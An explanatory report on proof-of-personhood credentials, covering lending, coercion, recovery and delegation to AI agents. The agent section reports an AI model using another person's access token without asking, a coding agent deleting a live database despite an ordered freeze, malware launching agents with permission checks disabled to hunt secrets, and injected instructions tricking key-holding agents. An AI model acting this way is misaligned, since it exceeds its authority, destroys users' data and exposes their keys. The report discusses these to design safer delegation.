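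The face check stops ordinary thieves and buyers like those of 2023, whose phones held a stranger's picture. A more skilled attacker can tamper with the phone itself. Ohlhaver and colleagues quote World's admission in its white paper that nobody can be sure the phone is running the right program or that its camera input is real. Someone who buys credentials in bulk has good reason to learn how to feed a recorded or generated face to the app.

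The check also cannot stop a holder who cooperates. A paid seller can take a selfie in a few seconds whenever the buyer asks. The check still makes mass rental harder, because a buyer who wants 2,000 votes needs 2,000 people to take selfies before the poll closes. Idena's operators managed that every few weeks, but they could schedule it.

According to World DAO's copy of the white paper, each service that verifies a credential chooses its own form of authentication. A ticket shop that wants a fast checkout may require none, in which case a stolen credential would still work there.

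Deep Face, the system behind World's badge on Zoom calls, is harder to fool because it also checks the video that the other participants see. But it confirms only that the person on screen holds that World ID. Mehta and Deshkumar found a job offering $60 an hour for posing as another person in job interviews and team calls. A stand-in with their own World ID would probably get the badge, because it shows that they are human but doesn't verify the name on the CV.

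According to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026), the Zoom service became generally available to business customers in October 2026. Staff may find it hard to refuse when there is an Orb in the office. Employees who enrol on a company phone must return it when they leave, and it holds the key to a credential that each person can have only once. They should add their own phone as soon as they enrol and remove the company's phone before returning it.

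A face check also gets in the way of people who need help. A man who handles his mother's bookings from another city can log in with her password, but he can't if the service also checks her face. Any service that requires the check needs another route for people like her, and people selling credentials will try that route too.

### Giving the seller something to lose

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed a way to raise $L$ in *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (2001). The holder's software encrypts a valuable secret $v$, such as the key to a bank account, so that the credential's private key $s$ will unlock it:

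$$C = E_s(v)$$

One scheme discourages people from selling or lending a credential by tying it to a secret that controls one of their accounts. It encrypts the account secret so that only the credential's own secret, $s$, can unlock it, then publishes the ciphertext $C$ with a proof that the contents are genuine. Nobody can read $C$ without $s$, but anyone who buys $s$ can also empty the account. In another version, the attached secrets are the holder's other credentials, so sharing one means sharing them all.

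Idena's locked coins made buyers afraid of the seller, who could still withdraw the money, whereas Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's scheme makes sellers afraid of the buyer. If Ana has $500 in the account and thinks there is a 10% chance that a buyer would take it, $L$ is $50, and a 50-cent offer no longer tempts her.

However, someone with an empty bank account has little to lose, and the people selling their accounts for a dollar or two are probably poor. Spouses who already know each other's passwords would also keep lending their credentials. A landlord or employer with power over the seller has other ways to get the key. The scheme also doesn't prevent renting, because the owner can keep $s$ and produce proofs on request. Ohlhaver and colleagues mention a more technical way to rent out a key, in which the owner puts it into secure hardware that lets a buyer use it only for one agreed purpose.

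Attaching a valuable secret to a credential does the most harm to people who never meant to share anything. A phishing victim who would have lost a credential worth a dollar now loses $500 as well. Attaching such a secret seems a bad idea in a scheme for the general public, because many holders can be fooled and sellers can rent out their credentials instead.

### Something to hand to a coercer

A face check does not stop an abusive husband from taking his wife's vote, because he can force her to look at the phone. In 2005 Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson suggested giving coerced voters fake credentials to hand over. A fake looks and behaves like the real one, but the system silently leaves votes cast with it out of the count. Fakes would also undermine vote buying, because buyers could not tell whether they had paid for a real credential.

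The voter must know which credential is real and be unable to prove it to anyone else. Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024), in *E-Vote Your Conscience*, tested a registration system called TRIP that does this with paper. After an official has checked the voter's identity, the voter enters a private booth, without a phone, and creates the real credential in four steps:

1. The voter scans a ticket from the official.
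2. A machine prints a code and a symbol on a receipt.
3. The voter picks any envelope with the same symbol, and the machine scans the code on the envelope.
4. The machine prints two more codes on the receipt.

For a fake, the voter scans an envelope first, and the machine then prints everything at once. The order matters because of how zero-knowledge proofs work. In one of the simplest, a prover with private key $x$ and public key $Y = G^x$ picks a random $r$ and commits to $A = G^r$. The checker then chooses a challenge $e$, and the prover answers $z = r + ex$. Anyone can confirm that

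$$G^z = A \times Y^e.$$

A prover who knows $e$ in advance can cheat by picking any $z$ and calculating $A = G^z / Y^e$ without knowing $x$. The resulting proof passes the same test as a real one. In TRIP, the envelope supplies the challenge, so only the person who saw whether the receipt or the envelope came first knows which proof is real. The voter marks each envelope in a way they will remember, and can make as many fakes as time allows.

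Merino and colleagues tried this with 150 people in a park near Boston, 120 of whom encountered fake credentials, which the study called "test credentials". Of these 120, 96% understood what the fakes were for, and 53% said they would make some in real life. Of all 150 participants, 83% created and used their credentials correctly. The system scored 70.4 for usability, a little above average and close to the scores of the email tools that made keys automatically. More than a fifth of the 120 had experienced coercion or vote buying or knew somebody who had.

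However, 10% of the 120 voted with a fake by mistake. The system could not have warned them, because a coercer would have seen the warning too. In an election with a million voters, if 53% made fakes and one in ten of those used the wrong one, about 53,000 genuine votes would be lost. The mistakes would lose more votes than the fakes saved unless more than 5% of voters would otherwise be coerced or sell their votes. The participants also voted minutes after registering, and nobody has tested whether people remember a mark on an envelope a year later.

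Fake credentials help proof of personhood only where whoever uses them cannot see whether they worked. In a secret poll or an anonymous rating system, the scheme can discard a fake's vote or rating without being noticed. But a husband who demands his wife's credential to buy tickets will find out whether the tickets arrive. Logins and cash rewards have the same problem, so fakes would not have hindered Idena's operators, who could see whether they had been paid in coins.

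### What each defence does to someone who loses a phone

| Defence | Effect on a distant thief | Effect on someone paid to send proofs | After an honest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key locked in one phone | Cannot copy the key, but can trick the owner into approving another | None | The key is gone, and only another device or a recovery agent can help |
| Face check | Blocks most thieves | Owner must be available each time | The new phone needs the enrolment picture from a backup or an Orb |
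| Valuable secret attached | Makes theft more rewarding | None | Owner must change the attached secret as well |
| Yearly visit | Ends access at the next visit | Adds a paid trip | The visit can also restore the account |
| Fake credentials | A thief may get a fake | Buyer cannot trust secret votes | Owner must restore the real one in private |

The harm from locking keys to the phone is the easiest to estimate. At the loss rates used earlier, a lock that rules out backups would shut out an extra 513,000 people a year in a scheme of 18 million, or nearly 3% of all holders. If a lockout is as bad as a theft, the lock is worth having only if more than that share of holders would otherwise lose their credentials to key copying each year.

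Much of that drawback disappears if each of the holder's devices makes its own locked key, which World's multi-key accounts would permit. But the devices have to be kept in different places, and many people own only a phone, so somebody must still be able to restore an account when the holder has no keys left.

Fake credentials need the most care here. If the woman in the earlier example loses her real credential, she has to go back to a booth, and her husband may insist on driving her there. If the recovery desk lets him stand at the counter with her, he will learn which credential works.

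Recovery can also make credentials harder to sell. If Ana sells her World ID and later has a recovery agent restore her account, her new key shuts out the buyer, and she can sell the account again. The easier this is, the less a buyer should pay, for the same reason that nobody wanted Idena accounts whose sellers could empty them. Issuers should announce widely that a holder can reclaim a sold account for free. Idena's notices reached few of the people who were hired, but bulk buyers of credentials have a strong reason to read such announcements.

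## Authorising an AI agent without giving it the credential

Thieves and buyers want to use a credential while its owner is elsewhere, and many owners will want this too, for honest reasons. Ana may ask an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for her, to buy concert tickets when they go on sale while she is at work. But the ticket shop requires proof that she is a person. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, point out that many agents will act for people who cannot deal with a website themselves or would rather not.

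Some websites refuse all agents. EconoTimes reports that Amazon blocked the agent Muse shortly after its launch, and that World cited this as an example of the friction to come. World has reason to stress the problem because it sells a remedy, but a blanket ban does tempt people to let their agents pose as them.

### The easy mistake

The quickest way to get an agent past a personhood check is to give it the phone's PIN, a copy of the key, or the login to the account that holds the backup. South and colleagues describe the same shortcut for payments, in which a user who wants a flight booked pastes credit card details and a budget into the agent's instructions. Only the agent's reliability then keeps it within the budget, and anyone who can trick the agent may get the card number.

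Leaving a key within the agent's reach is a less obvious mistake than handing it over, but it can also get the key stolen. Many agents run on their owner's computer and can open any file that the owner can. In August 2025 attackers slipped malicious code into Nx, a widely used tool for building software. On infected computers the code looked for AI coding agents, started them with their permission checks switched off, and told them to list files likely to hold cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets. It then posted what it found on the code-sharing site GitHub, in the victim's own account.

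An agent can also take a key when no attacker is involved. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that the model, given a GitHub task without a login, had found someone else's access token and used it instead of asking the user to log in. In effect, the model treated the instruction to finish the task as permission to use any key that would let it do so.

Telling an agent what not to do is weak protection. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database even though its user, Jason Lemkin, had ordered a freeze on all changes. South and colleagues conclude that instructions in ordinary language are too unreliable to be the only control.

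A secure chip would have kept a key off the Nx attackers' list, but an agent that can operate the phone can get signatures from the chip, as a virus can. *Proof of Personhood and Agent Wallets Explained*, by human.tech, which sells wallets for agents, says that giving an agent the key is like making a new team member an administrator on their first day.

An agent that uses its owner's login can also mislead an honest service. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a medical portal as the doctor. The portal opens the whole record, including a video that the agent cannot process. The doctor overlooks a routine caveat in the agent's diagnosis. If the login had identified the agent as text-only, the portal could have asked a person to look at the video.

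### A separate key and a signed permission

Delegation gives the agent a key of its own and a permission that the owner can limit and withdraw. For Ana's tickets it could work like this:

1. The agent's software makes a key pair, with private key $a$ and public key $A$.
2. Ana's phone shows her a statement: this agent may buy two tickets to this concert, for at most $150, until midnight on Friday. She approves it, and the phone signs it with her private key $s$.
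3. The agent sends the shop its order, signed with $a$, together with Ana's statement.
4. The shop checks both signatures, compares the order with the statement, and checks that Ana has not cancelled it.
5. If Ana changes her mind, she cancels the statement and the shop refuses the next order.

In symbols, with $m$ for the order,

$$D = (A,\ \text{scope},\ \text{limit},\ \text{expiry}), \qquad \sigma_D = \text{Sign}_s(D), \qquad \sigma_m = \text{Sign}_a(m).$$

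Because $D$ contains $A$, the statement is useless to anyone without $a$. Someone who steals $a$ can buy two tickets before Friday, but cannot vote as Ana, add a device to her account or appoint a new recovery agent.

South and colleagues build their version on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one site with an account at another, or let a calendar app read an airline booking. The user logs in to a provider, registers the agent there, and signs a delegation token. The token refers to a record about the user and another about the agent, which can include what the agent is unable to do. The token also has an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the user has cancelled it.

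This suits an office, where the employer already knows everyone, better than it suits proof of personhood, because the provider knows who the user is and can see where the agent goes. As an alternative, South and colleagues discuss credentials that reveal only selected facts, though the tools for cancelling those are less mature. A personhood scheme would replace Ana's visible signature with a zero-knowledge proof that some enrolled person signed $D$, and add her nullifier for the shop. The shop would learn that one real person it had not yet served had authorised this agent.

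The spending limit needs more care than the other terms, because a shop sees only its own sales. An agent with a general permission to spend $150 could spend that much in each of ten shops, and each shop would see an order within the limit. Only a party that sees all the payments can enforce a total. *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Face ID Approval for Agent Purchases* (Levytam, 2026) describes a wallet that has the agent pay with tokenised cards, which use stand-in numbers to keep the real one private, and asks the owner to approve each purchase. In November 2026, ChatGPT Wallet was launching for eligible US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro.

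### What people can use now

World's toolkit for agents, AgentKit, appeared in March 2026. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, describes it as helping bots "borrow a person's humanity". Browserbase runs web browsers for agents, and its *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* explains how the toolkit works with its service. The owner, who must have passed the Orb check, registers the address of the agent's wallet in AgentBook, a public registry on World Chain. Before each session, the agent signs a short-lived message naming the site. The service checks the signature and looks up the wallet in the registry. Ana's World ID key stays on her phone throughout, which is better than lending it.

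The chief product officer of Tools for Humanity compared this to a power of attorney, according to The Paypers. A power of attorney normally states what the holder may do. In the procedure Browserbase describes, the service receives proof that a verified person is behind the agent, but no information about what that person has allowed it to do. AgentKit therefore covers the agent's own key and the service's check on the person, but leaves limits on the agent's scope and spending to other software.

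World later opened AgentKit to individuals as well as developers. Unchained reports that users connect their World ID through an interface called ToolRouter, generate an API key and link an agent such as Claude Code or OpenClaw. An API key is a password for software, so this gives ordinary users one more secret to copy and paste, which they could leak. An owner who notices a leak can replace the key without losing the World ID.

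Failures are also easy to miss, and the owner may learn of them from the bill. If an agent's proof is invalid, Browserbase gives it a standard browser without an error message. The search company Exa offers free searches to agents with a verified owner, but it sends an unregistered agent the normal request for payment, and the reply never shows how many free searches remain. PGP users also got no warning when they sent unencrypted mail.

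Several other products are at an earlier stage. World's package for banks, announced on 19 October 2026, combines AgentKit with the World ID app and the Zoom check. All three were already available, but World's partners are still exploring how to use them, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026). The World ID app includes a screen for managing agents, and in April World demonstrated a selfie check for authorising them, as Biometric Update reported. In a post of 2 October, World discussed how people might delegate their proofs to agents and named OpenAI's "dots" as an example, but announced no integration with OpenAI.

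The identity app Self, which is separate from World, advertises an "Agent ID" that delegates its users' credentials to an agent. The companies Proof and Superfluid are still testing a wallet in which an agent presents a reusable identity credential when it proposes a payment (Jadhav, 2026, *Proof, Superfluid test reusable identity for AI-agent wallet*).

Common standards are at an even earlier stage. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a white paper published by the OpenID Foundation, sets out the issues. The FIDO Alliance, which maintains the passkey standards, has begun work on agents, and one supporter on its board described the hard part as "binding human intent to agent action". In March 2026 the company Vouched gave its delegation standard, now called KYA-OS, to the Decentralized Identity Foundation. A group on agent identity at the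 web standards body W3C was proposed that April and began without a chair.

IETF's *HDP Agentic Delegation* (2026), a draft that was due to expire in September 2026, addresses a case that a simple permission doesn't settle, in which Ana's agent passes part of a job to another agent, which passes part of it to a third. A safe rule is that each step can only narrow the permission it received. If Ana allowed $150 until Friday, no later agent should be able to spend $151 or act on Saturday. Cancelling the first permission should also cancel all the rest.

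### One person with fifty agents

Agents worsen the old problem of one party having many accounts, because a person can start another agent in seconds. A World engineer told DL Research that the team had seen this on Moltbook, an early platform for AI agents, where some users ran large networks of bots and others pretended to be bots.

Suppose that Ana runs 50 agents. Exa gives each verified person 100 free requests a month. If it counted by agent, Ana would get $50 \times 100 = 5{,}000$. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, it looks up each agent's wallet in AgentBook, gets an anonymous code for the person behind it, and keeps one counter for that code. Ana's 50 agents therefore share 100 requests, or two each. (Exa counts searches and page contents separately, so she may get 100 of each.)

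World demonstrated the same rule by giving away 500 hats. Agents found the shop, applied the discount and completed the orders, and Unchained reports that using extra agents did not get anyone an extra hat. Ana's own visits must count against the same code, or she could claim one hat herself and another through an agent.

The shared count also lets the service link the agents. If one of Ana's agents searches for divorce lawyers, another for flats in Leeds and a third for jobs in her profession, Exa can see that all three work for the same person. A few such searches may be enough to identify her, even though the code contains no name.

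AgentBook appears to extend this link beyond one service. An ordinary World ID proof gives every site a different nullifier, but AgentBook is a single registry, so Exa and Browserbase would look up the same wallet and presumably get the same code. They could then compare records. Browserbase also tells developers that one wallet can make the payments and sign the proofs "for convenience". Payments on a public blockchain are visible to everyone, so using one wallet for both would link Ana's agent and her code to her spending. A thief who copied that wallet's key would also get both the money and the standing of a verified person's agent.

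A separate code for each service would remove the link between services. But in World ID 4.0, only a key on Ana's account can authorise a new nullifier, so the agent must go back to her phone whenever it visits a shop the phone has not prepared for. A registry with one code per person lets the agent use any service without going back to the phone.

A service that only needs a limit can avoid linking the agents at all. Ana's phone makes 100 numbered nullifiers each month:

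$$N_i = H(s, \text{service}, \text{month}, i), \qquad 1 \le i \le 100.$$

Each code $N_i$ comes with a zero-knowledge proof that $i$ lies between 1 and 100, which does not reveal $i$. The phone gives each agent two codes. The service accepts any code it has not seen before, and each owner has only 100. Belshaw's *Securing Verifiable Credentials for a world of agentic AI* describes a similar idea, called PACT, in which every use of a credential lowers a counter, and compares it to a turnstile. With these codes, however, the service cannot ban an owner. If one agent sends spam, the service can refuse that agent's two codes but cannot tell which other codes belong to the same owner.

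| What the service counts | Free requests for Ana's 50 agents | What it can link | Whom it can ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's key | 5,000 | Each agent's own requests | One agent at a time |
| One code per person, the same everywhere | 100 | All 50 agents, across services | Ana, everywhere |
| One code per person and service | 100 | All 50 agents at that service | Ana, at that service |
| One code per person, service and month | 100 | One month's requests at that service | Ana, until the month ends |
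| 100 numbered codes a month | 100 | Nothing | Nobody |

For a search engine, the monthly code or the numbered codes seem the better choice, since it loses little more than the free allowance to abuse. A forum needs lasting bans, so it has to accept the link. In *zkagent*, hamr0 plans to give all of a person's agents the same anonymous tag on each website, derived from the person's passport, so that a ban covers every agent. The software does not exist yet.

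If an attacker takes over one of Ana's 50 agents and posts spam, a ban on the shared code also silences the other 49 and Ana herself. Services should block the offending agent's key first and ban the person only if more of that person's agents misbehave. This gives a spammer a few extra attempts, but most owners of a misbehaving agent will have done nothing wrong beyond choosing a bad agent.

Delegation also makes it easier to lend a credential, since a seller can register a buyer's agent once and keep the phone. A face check at each use cannot catch this, because agents are not expected to pass one. The registration should therefore expire, and renewing it should require a face check of the owner.

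### Reading, approving and cancelling

Each permission gives users more to read, and most don't read it. In a 2012 study, Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory to see how they responded to the permissions apps requested at installation. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions, and only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about their meaning. What an agent is allowed to do is harder to understand than an app's request to use the camera.

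South and colleagues suggest that users describe what they want in their own words and let a language model turn it into strict rules. In their example, a user allows an agent into the folders for "projectAlpha" but not the financial ones. The model lists the folders, blocks one called "financials2023", and shows the user the result to correct or approve. Ordinary software then enforces the rules, so they hold even if somebody tricks the agent. But if the user approves the rules without reading them, any mistranslation stays in force. Ana is more likely to spot an error in "this agent can spend $150 on tickets and cannot vote for you" than in a page of rules.

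The other way to control an agent is to ask the owner whenever something important comes up. South and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to "prompt fatigue", in which users approve without looking. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure doesn't show how many prompts they read, and most were probably harmless. But people learn to stop reading when requests are harmless, as they did with Signal's safety number notices.

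Suppose that Ana gets 20 prompts a day and should refuse one in a thousand, or about seven a year. If she reads 17% of the prompts, the share in the Android study, she will catch one bad request and approve six. If fixed rules cut the prompts to two a day, still passed every bad request on to her, and she read half of the prompts, she would catch three or four. Anthropic found that confining Claude Code to approved folders and websites cut its prompts by 84% in internal use, so a reduction of about this size is realistic for coding. Shopping and correspondence may have more cases that are hard to cover with fixed rules.

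Requiring a fingerprint or face scan for each approval, as ChatGPT Wallet does with Face ID, makes it hard for the agent to approve its own request. Burt (2026) reports in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* that the company Token has also introduced a fingerprint check for agents. Such a check proves that Ana was there, but she can pass it without reading the request. It makes sense for purchases and votes, but if she had to do it for every search, she would soon do it out of habit.

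Permissions also accumulate unless owners remember to cancel them. The number in force is roughly the number granted each month multiplied by the months each one lasts. If Ana authorises two agents a month and never cancels, she has 24 permissions in force after a year and 120 after five. If each permission expires after a month, she has about two, even if she never cancels any.

Short-lived permissions need renewing more often, so users see more prompts. With 50 agents and monthly renewal, Ana would face 600 renewals a year, so software should let her renew a group of agents at once. It should also set one spending limit for the group, because 50 agents limited to $20 a month each can together spend $1,000 a month, and she may not have added that up.

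### Agents that look after keys

Since people are so bad at looking after keys, an agent might do this tedious work for them. It could test a backup every month, warn that two of five guardians had changed their phone numbers, renew a credential on time and recognise a fake support message. It could also follow up the 33 harmless safety number notices a year that people reasonably ignore.

If an agent's reminders and tests halved the number of failed backups, about 84,000 of the 167,000 people locked out each year in the earlier estimate would keep their access. No study has measured whether agents would achieve this, and owners would still have to act on the reminders.

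The case against delegating to an AI agent is strongest when the agent holds the key itself. A thief could plant instructions in any email or web page the agent reads, and the key makes the agent worth tricking. If 18 million agents each held a key and one in a thousand fell for this each year, thieves would take 18,000 credentials annually. A flaw in one popular agent could expose far more at once, as a hack of a custodian can.

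The company that runs the agents would also gain power over the count. If one provider's agents kept the keys for a tenth of the 18 million, it could cast 1.8 million votes. Idena's operators got control of accounts by paying people, whereas users would give this provider control because it was convenient. Like the customers of a dishonest custodian, they might never know that it had misused their keys.

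An AI agent can do most of the useful jobs without the key. With read-only access, it can watch the list of devices, check that the holder's entry in a public log has not changed, and remind the holder to test their backup. It could also be allowed to freeze the account for a day or two when an unfamiliar device appears. If someone tricked the agent, it might lock the holder out for that time, but it could not let anyone else in.

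World's accounts do not seem to offer a watch-only role, so an agent that held one of Ana's keys could probably remove all the others. Until issuers add such a role, owners should not give their agents a key. The agent should also run somewhere other than Ana's phone and its cloud account, so that she does not lose the agent when she loses the phone.

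## Choosing among the designs in use

World ID is one of several designs that divide a user's seven jobs among a person, a phone and an institution. Some designs leave the user no key to look after. Others rely on friends, regular gatherings or accounts the user already has. The designs differ most when a user loses a phone, skips a step or considers lending a credential to someone else.

### An eye scan and a key

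World ID users who lose their phone can recover through an encrypted backup or, since April 2026, a recovery agent, and both methods can leave their nullifiers unchanged. A face check discourages people from lending their credentials, but only at services that use it. Tools for Humanity publishes how many people enrol and how often they use their credentials, but it does not appear to publish how many lose access, how many regain it, or how many honest people the Orb rejects.

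Ide and Sharma offer limited evidence from before version 4.0. They reviewed 15 verification systems, had two interface specialists assess how easily a user could sign up, and read app-store comments, including 1,523 on World App. At the time, the app asked users to connect a Google Drive account for backup, and they expected problems for anyone who did not finish that step. One interviewee on the US West Coast called the trip to an Orb impractical.

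Several parties can cut off a World ID user. A service can ban a nullifier, an issuer can decline to renew a credential, and a recovery agent can give the account a new key. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the cost of fake identities, points out that the limit of one credential per person holds only to the extent that people cannot resell credentials, share them, or have software generate them.

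### Government wallets

A state can start from records it already has. The European Union's wallet law requires every member state to offer at least one digital identity wallet, an app that holds a person's identity data and documents such as a driving licence, by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three countries had delivered by mid-September. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted the Latvian official Gatis Ozols as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements, so even the early wallets may not count as finished. Nobody yet has failure rates from ordinary use, and the only evidence is the law and the technical plans.

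Germany's plans are the most detailed on lost phones. The private keys sit on the wallet provider's servers, and the user unlocks them with a PIN, so a thief with the phone alone should not get far. BMI's *Wallet Revocation*, from the German interior ministry, describes how a user cancels a lost wallet:

1. During setup, the provider's server makes a random revocation code, sends it to the app and keeps only a hash of it.
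2. The app offers to copy the code to the clipboard, put it in a PDF, or save it in a password manager.
3. After losing the phone, the user enters the code on a website.
4. The provider marks the wallet as cancelled. The office that issued the identity data notices this and cancels the data too, for good.

The app makes the user tap one of the three options but does not check that the code was saved. On an iPhone, a copied code disappears from the clipboard after 60 seconds, so a user can tap "copy", finish the setup and have no saved code. The app's settings will show the code again, but that does not help a user who has lost the phone. PGP's revocation certificate had the same weakness. The German code is safer to leave lying around, however, because anyone who finds it can cancel the wallet but cannot use it.

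Regaining access should be easier than with World ID. According to BMI's *Ecosystem Architecture*, users prove their identity with the physical national ID card when the wallet first receives their data, so the same card presumably works with a new phone. Suppose one in five people who lose a phone cannot use the card, because it was stolen with the phone or they have forgotten its PIN. In a scheme of 18 million people with 540,000 lost phones a year, 108,000 people a year would have to visit the national ID office. These offices already replace lost cards for people with no other proof of identity, and no other issuer of personhood credentials has much practice in this.

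The law requires states to make cancellation possible when the user asks for it, when the wallet is compromised, or when the user dies. States must also suspend their wallets after a serious breach and withdraw them if they have not fixed the problem within three months. The German provider can cancel every wallet on a type of phone with a newly found flaw. If that type made up 2% of phones in a scheme of 18 million, 360,000 people would lose their wallets at once, two-thirds as many as lose a phone in a year. Italia's *Wallet Instance Lifecycle*, part of the Italian technical rules, adds illegal activities reported by judicial or supervisory bodies to the grounds for cancelling. Italia's *Wallet Instance Revocation* requires the provider to tell the user about a cancellation within 24 hours and explain why, but leaves each provider to decide how supervisory bodies submit their requests.

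Sitouah, Esposito and Bruschi (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0*, warn that a central identity provider can restrict people's access arbitrarily. They also cite Kutyłowski and others, who found that privileged bodies could trace some of the pseudonyms the technical guidelines suggest, which would endanger whistleblowers. The law does contain a strong safeguard against being cut off, because using a wallet is voluntary and nobody may put people at a disadvantage in work or services for not having one. It also gives each user a log of the wallet's transactions, where Ana could spot a visit she never made.

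People will have good reason not to lend these wallets. Each must let its owner sign documents with full legal effect, so a borrower with the phone and PIN could sign a contract in the owner's name. The valuable secret that Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed to attach would deter lending in the same way. Both deterrents would also let a phisher do more harm to a victim.

However, the wallets do not limit each person to one pseudonym. A service with no legal need for a name must accept a pseudonym, and users can make another in their wallet. To allow only one purchase per person, a ticket shop would need either an intermediary that checks identity data and gives each person a fixed number of tokens, as in Porcelli's proposal, or a lawful reason to ask for names.

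### A body check with no key

India's Aadhaar, the largest biometric identity system, gives users no private key to lose. It has about 1.34 billion living holders, and more than 3,100 benefit schemes use it, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026). At a ration shop, a customer gives a 12-digit number and puts a finger on a reader, and the central database compares the print with the one on file. According to *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025), the system cannot find a person from biometrics alone, so every check needs the number. Someone who loses a phone or card has to find the number again, but a stranger who learns the number gains little without the holder's finger.

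A biometric has to match every time it is used, though, and often it does not. In 2018 UIDAI, the authority that runs Aadhaar, admitted a 12% failure rate for government services, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*. A more recent opinion column, Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis*, puts the rate at 6.5%, or 20.3 million failures in 312 million biometric checks a month. The column's totals are doubtful, because it also mentions 96 million biometric checks a day, or nearly 2.9 billion a month. Its failure rate is more believable, since it fits the success rates of 93.5% to 95% it also reports.

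A rate per check does not show how many people go without. If failures struck at random, a customer who tried three times would almost always succeed, because $0.065^3$ is about 0.03%. But the column says that failures concentrate among manual labourers, whose fingerprints wear down. Suppose that one customer in ten has worn fingertips and fails 56% of the time, while the others fail 1% of the time. The average is still 6.5%, but the share of customers who fail three times in a row is

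$$0.1 \times 0.56^3 + 0.9 \times 0.01^3 \approx 1.8\%.$$

A shop with 1,000 customers would then turn away 18 instead of fewer than one, and mostly the same people each month. Iris and face checks help some of them. Aadhaar's face check had reached 2 billion uses by August 2025, double the total six months earlier, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Aadhaar Face Authentication Sets New Benchmark* (2025). The face check needs a smartphone and a connection, which the poorest users are least likely to have.

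The best evidence of the harm comes from a study of food rations in the state of Jharkhand. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, found that stricter biometric requirements reduced corruption but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. Critics in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* dispute the benefit, arguing that the experiment itself showed no fall in theft after fingerprint checks arrived.

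Indian law entitles people who fail the check to another way of proving who they are. According to the column, nobody tracks whether shops provide it. Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny* reports that members of parliament across parties have raised the same worry about eligible people going without.

UIDAI can change any record in the database directly, so it can also deactivate any holder's number. It deactivates the numbers of people who have died, according to its annual report for 2024–25, so a clerical error could deactivate the number of someone alive. Other departments can cut people off from benefits without changing their Aadhaar records. The column estimates that about 30 million ration cards were cancelled because names or addresses failed to match across databases.

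Lending an Aadhaar identity is harder than lending a key, because the borrower would need the owner's finger. But the person who runs the reader or the enrolment desk can still cheat, and the annual report mentions overcharging and fraud by enrolment agents. Privacy is much weaker than with a nullifier. The ministry says that UIDAI does not record what each check was for, but every check passes through UIDAI's database, and the law allows UIDAI to disclose the records for national security.

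Humanode, a blockchain that lets each person run one node, uses a 3D face scan in a similar way. Ide and Sharma found that the scan may be difficult for people without good lighting and a suitable camera. Its failure rate with ordinary users is unknown.

### Vouching

BrightID uses a map of who knows whom to judge whether each member is likely to be a separate person. The reasoning is that a cheat can invent thousands of accounts and connect them to one another, but can persuade only a few real people to connect to them. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes defences that start from members known to be honest and take short random walks, moving to a random friend at each step.

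Suppose 10,000 real members have 20 connections each, and 50 of those connections lead to fake accounts. A random walk among the real members then has a $50/200{,}000$, or 0.025%, chance of crossing to a fake account at each step. After ten steps, about 0.25% of walks have reached the fakes, whether there are a hundred fakes or a million. Accounts that the walks rarely reach get low scores.

The calculation assumes that the real members all know each other well. A newcomer at the edge of the map with two connections is nearly as hard to reach as a fake. The same paper cites a proof by Schoenebeck and others that attacks at the edge defeat this kind of defence. Lowering the threshold lets in fakes who have befriended newcomers, and raising it shuts the newcomers out. A BrightID user in Ide and Sharma's review complained that it was hard to find people to connect with.

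Losing the phone is worse, because BrightID restores an account through contacts the user has chosen beforehand. One reviewer complained that without them "you cannot get your account back". Users in that position have to open a new account, and some lose whatever they had built up in the old one. If the old account stays in BrightID's map of connections while friends connect to the new one, the person may count twice. Ide and Sharma also called the recovery process tedious and its rules unclear.

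Proof of Humanity publishes a video of each applicant's face. This makes duplicates easier to spot, but it also gives material to anyone who wants to fake the applicant's face. Someone who has lost a key can at least point to the video as evidence of their identity. The review found no way to correct a mistake during registration.

In these schemes the other members and the operators decide who stays. Kleros, an online arbitration service, runs Proof of Humanity, so it presumably makes the final decision on disputes there. BrightID's users depend on the friends who connected to them and on whoever picks the starting members. Removing the starting members would not help, because Cheng and Friedman proved that no method that treats all members alike can withstand fake accounts, though some that favour particular members can.

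### Live events

Live events replace stored proof with attendance. Everyone appears at the same time, so nobody can appear twice. Idena held its events online and relied on puzzles. Ford and Strauss proposed holding pseudonym parties in halls. Encointer, a local currency project, also holds its meetings in halls. It assigns members to small groups, where they use their phones to confirm one another's presence.

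If such a user loses a phone, they wait at most until the next event to recover. The interval between events matters more than in other designs, because a shorter one reduces that wait but makes attendance more of a burden. Suppose events take place every two weeks and a member attends 95% of the time. The chance of attending all 26 in a year is $0.95^{26}$, or about 26%. If one miss ended a membership, about three-quarters of such members would lose theirs within the year. If it took two misses in a row, only about 6% would.

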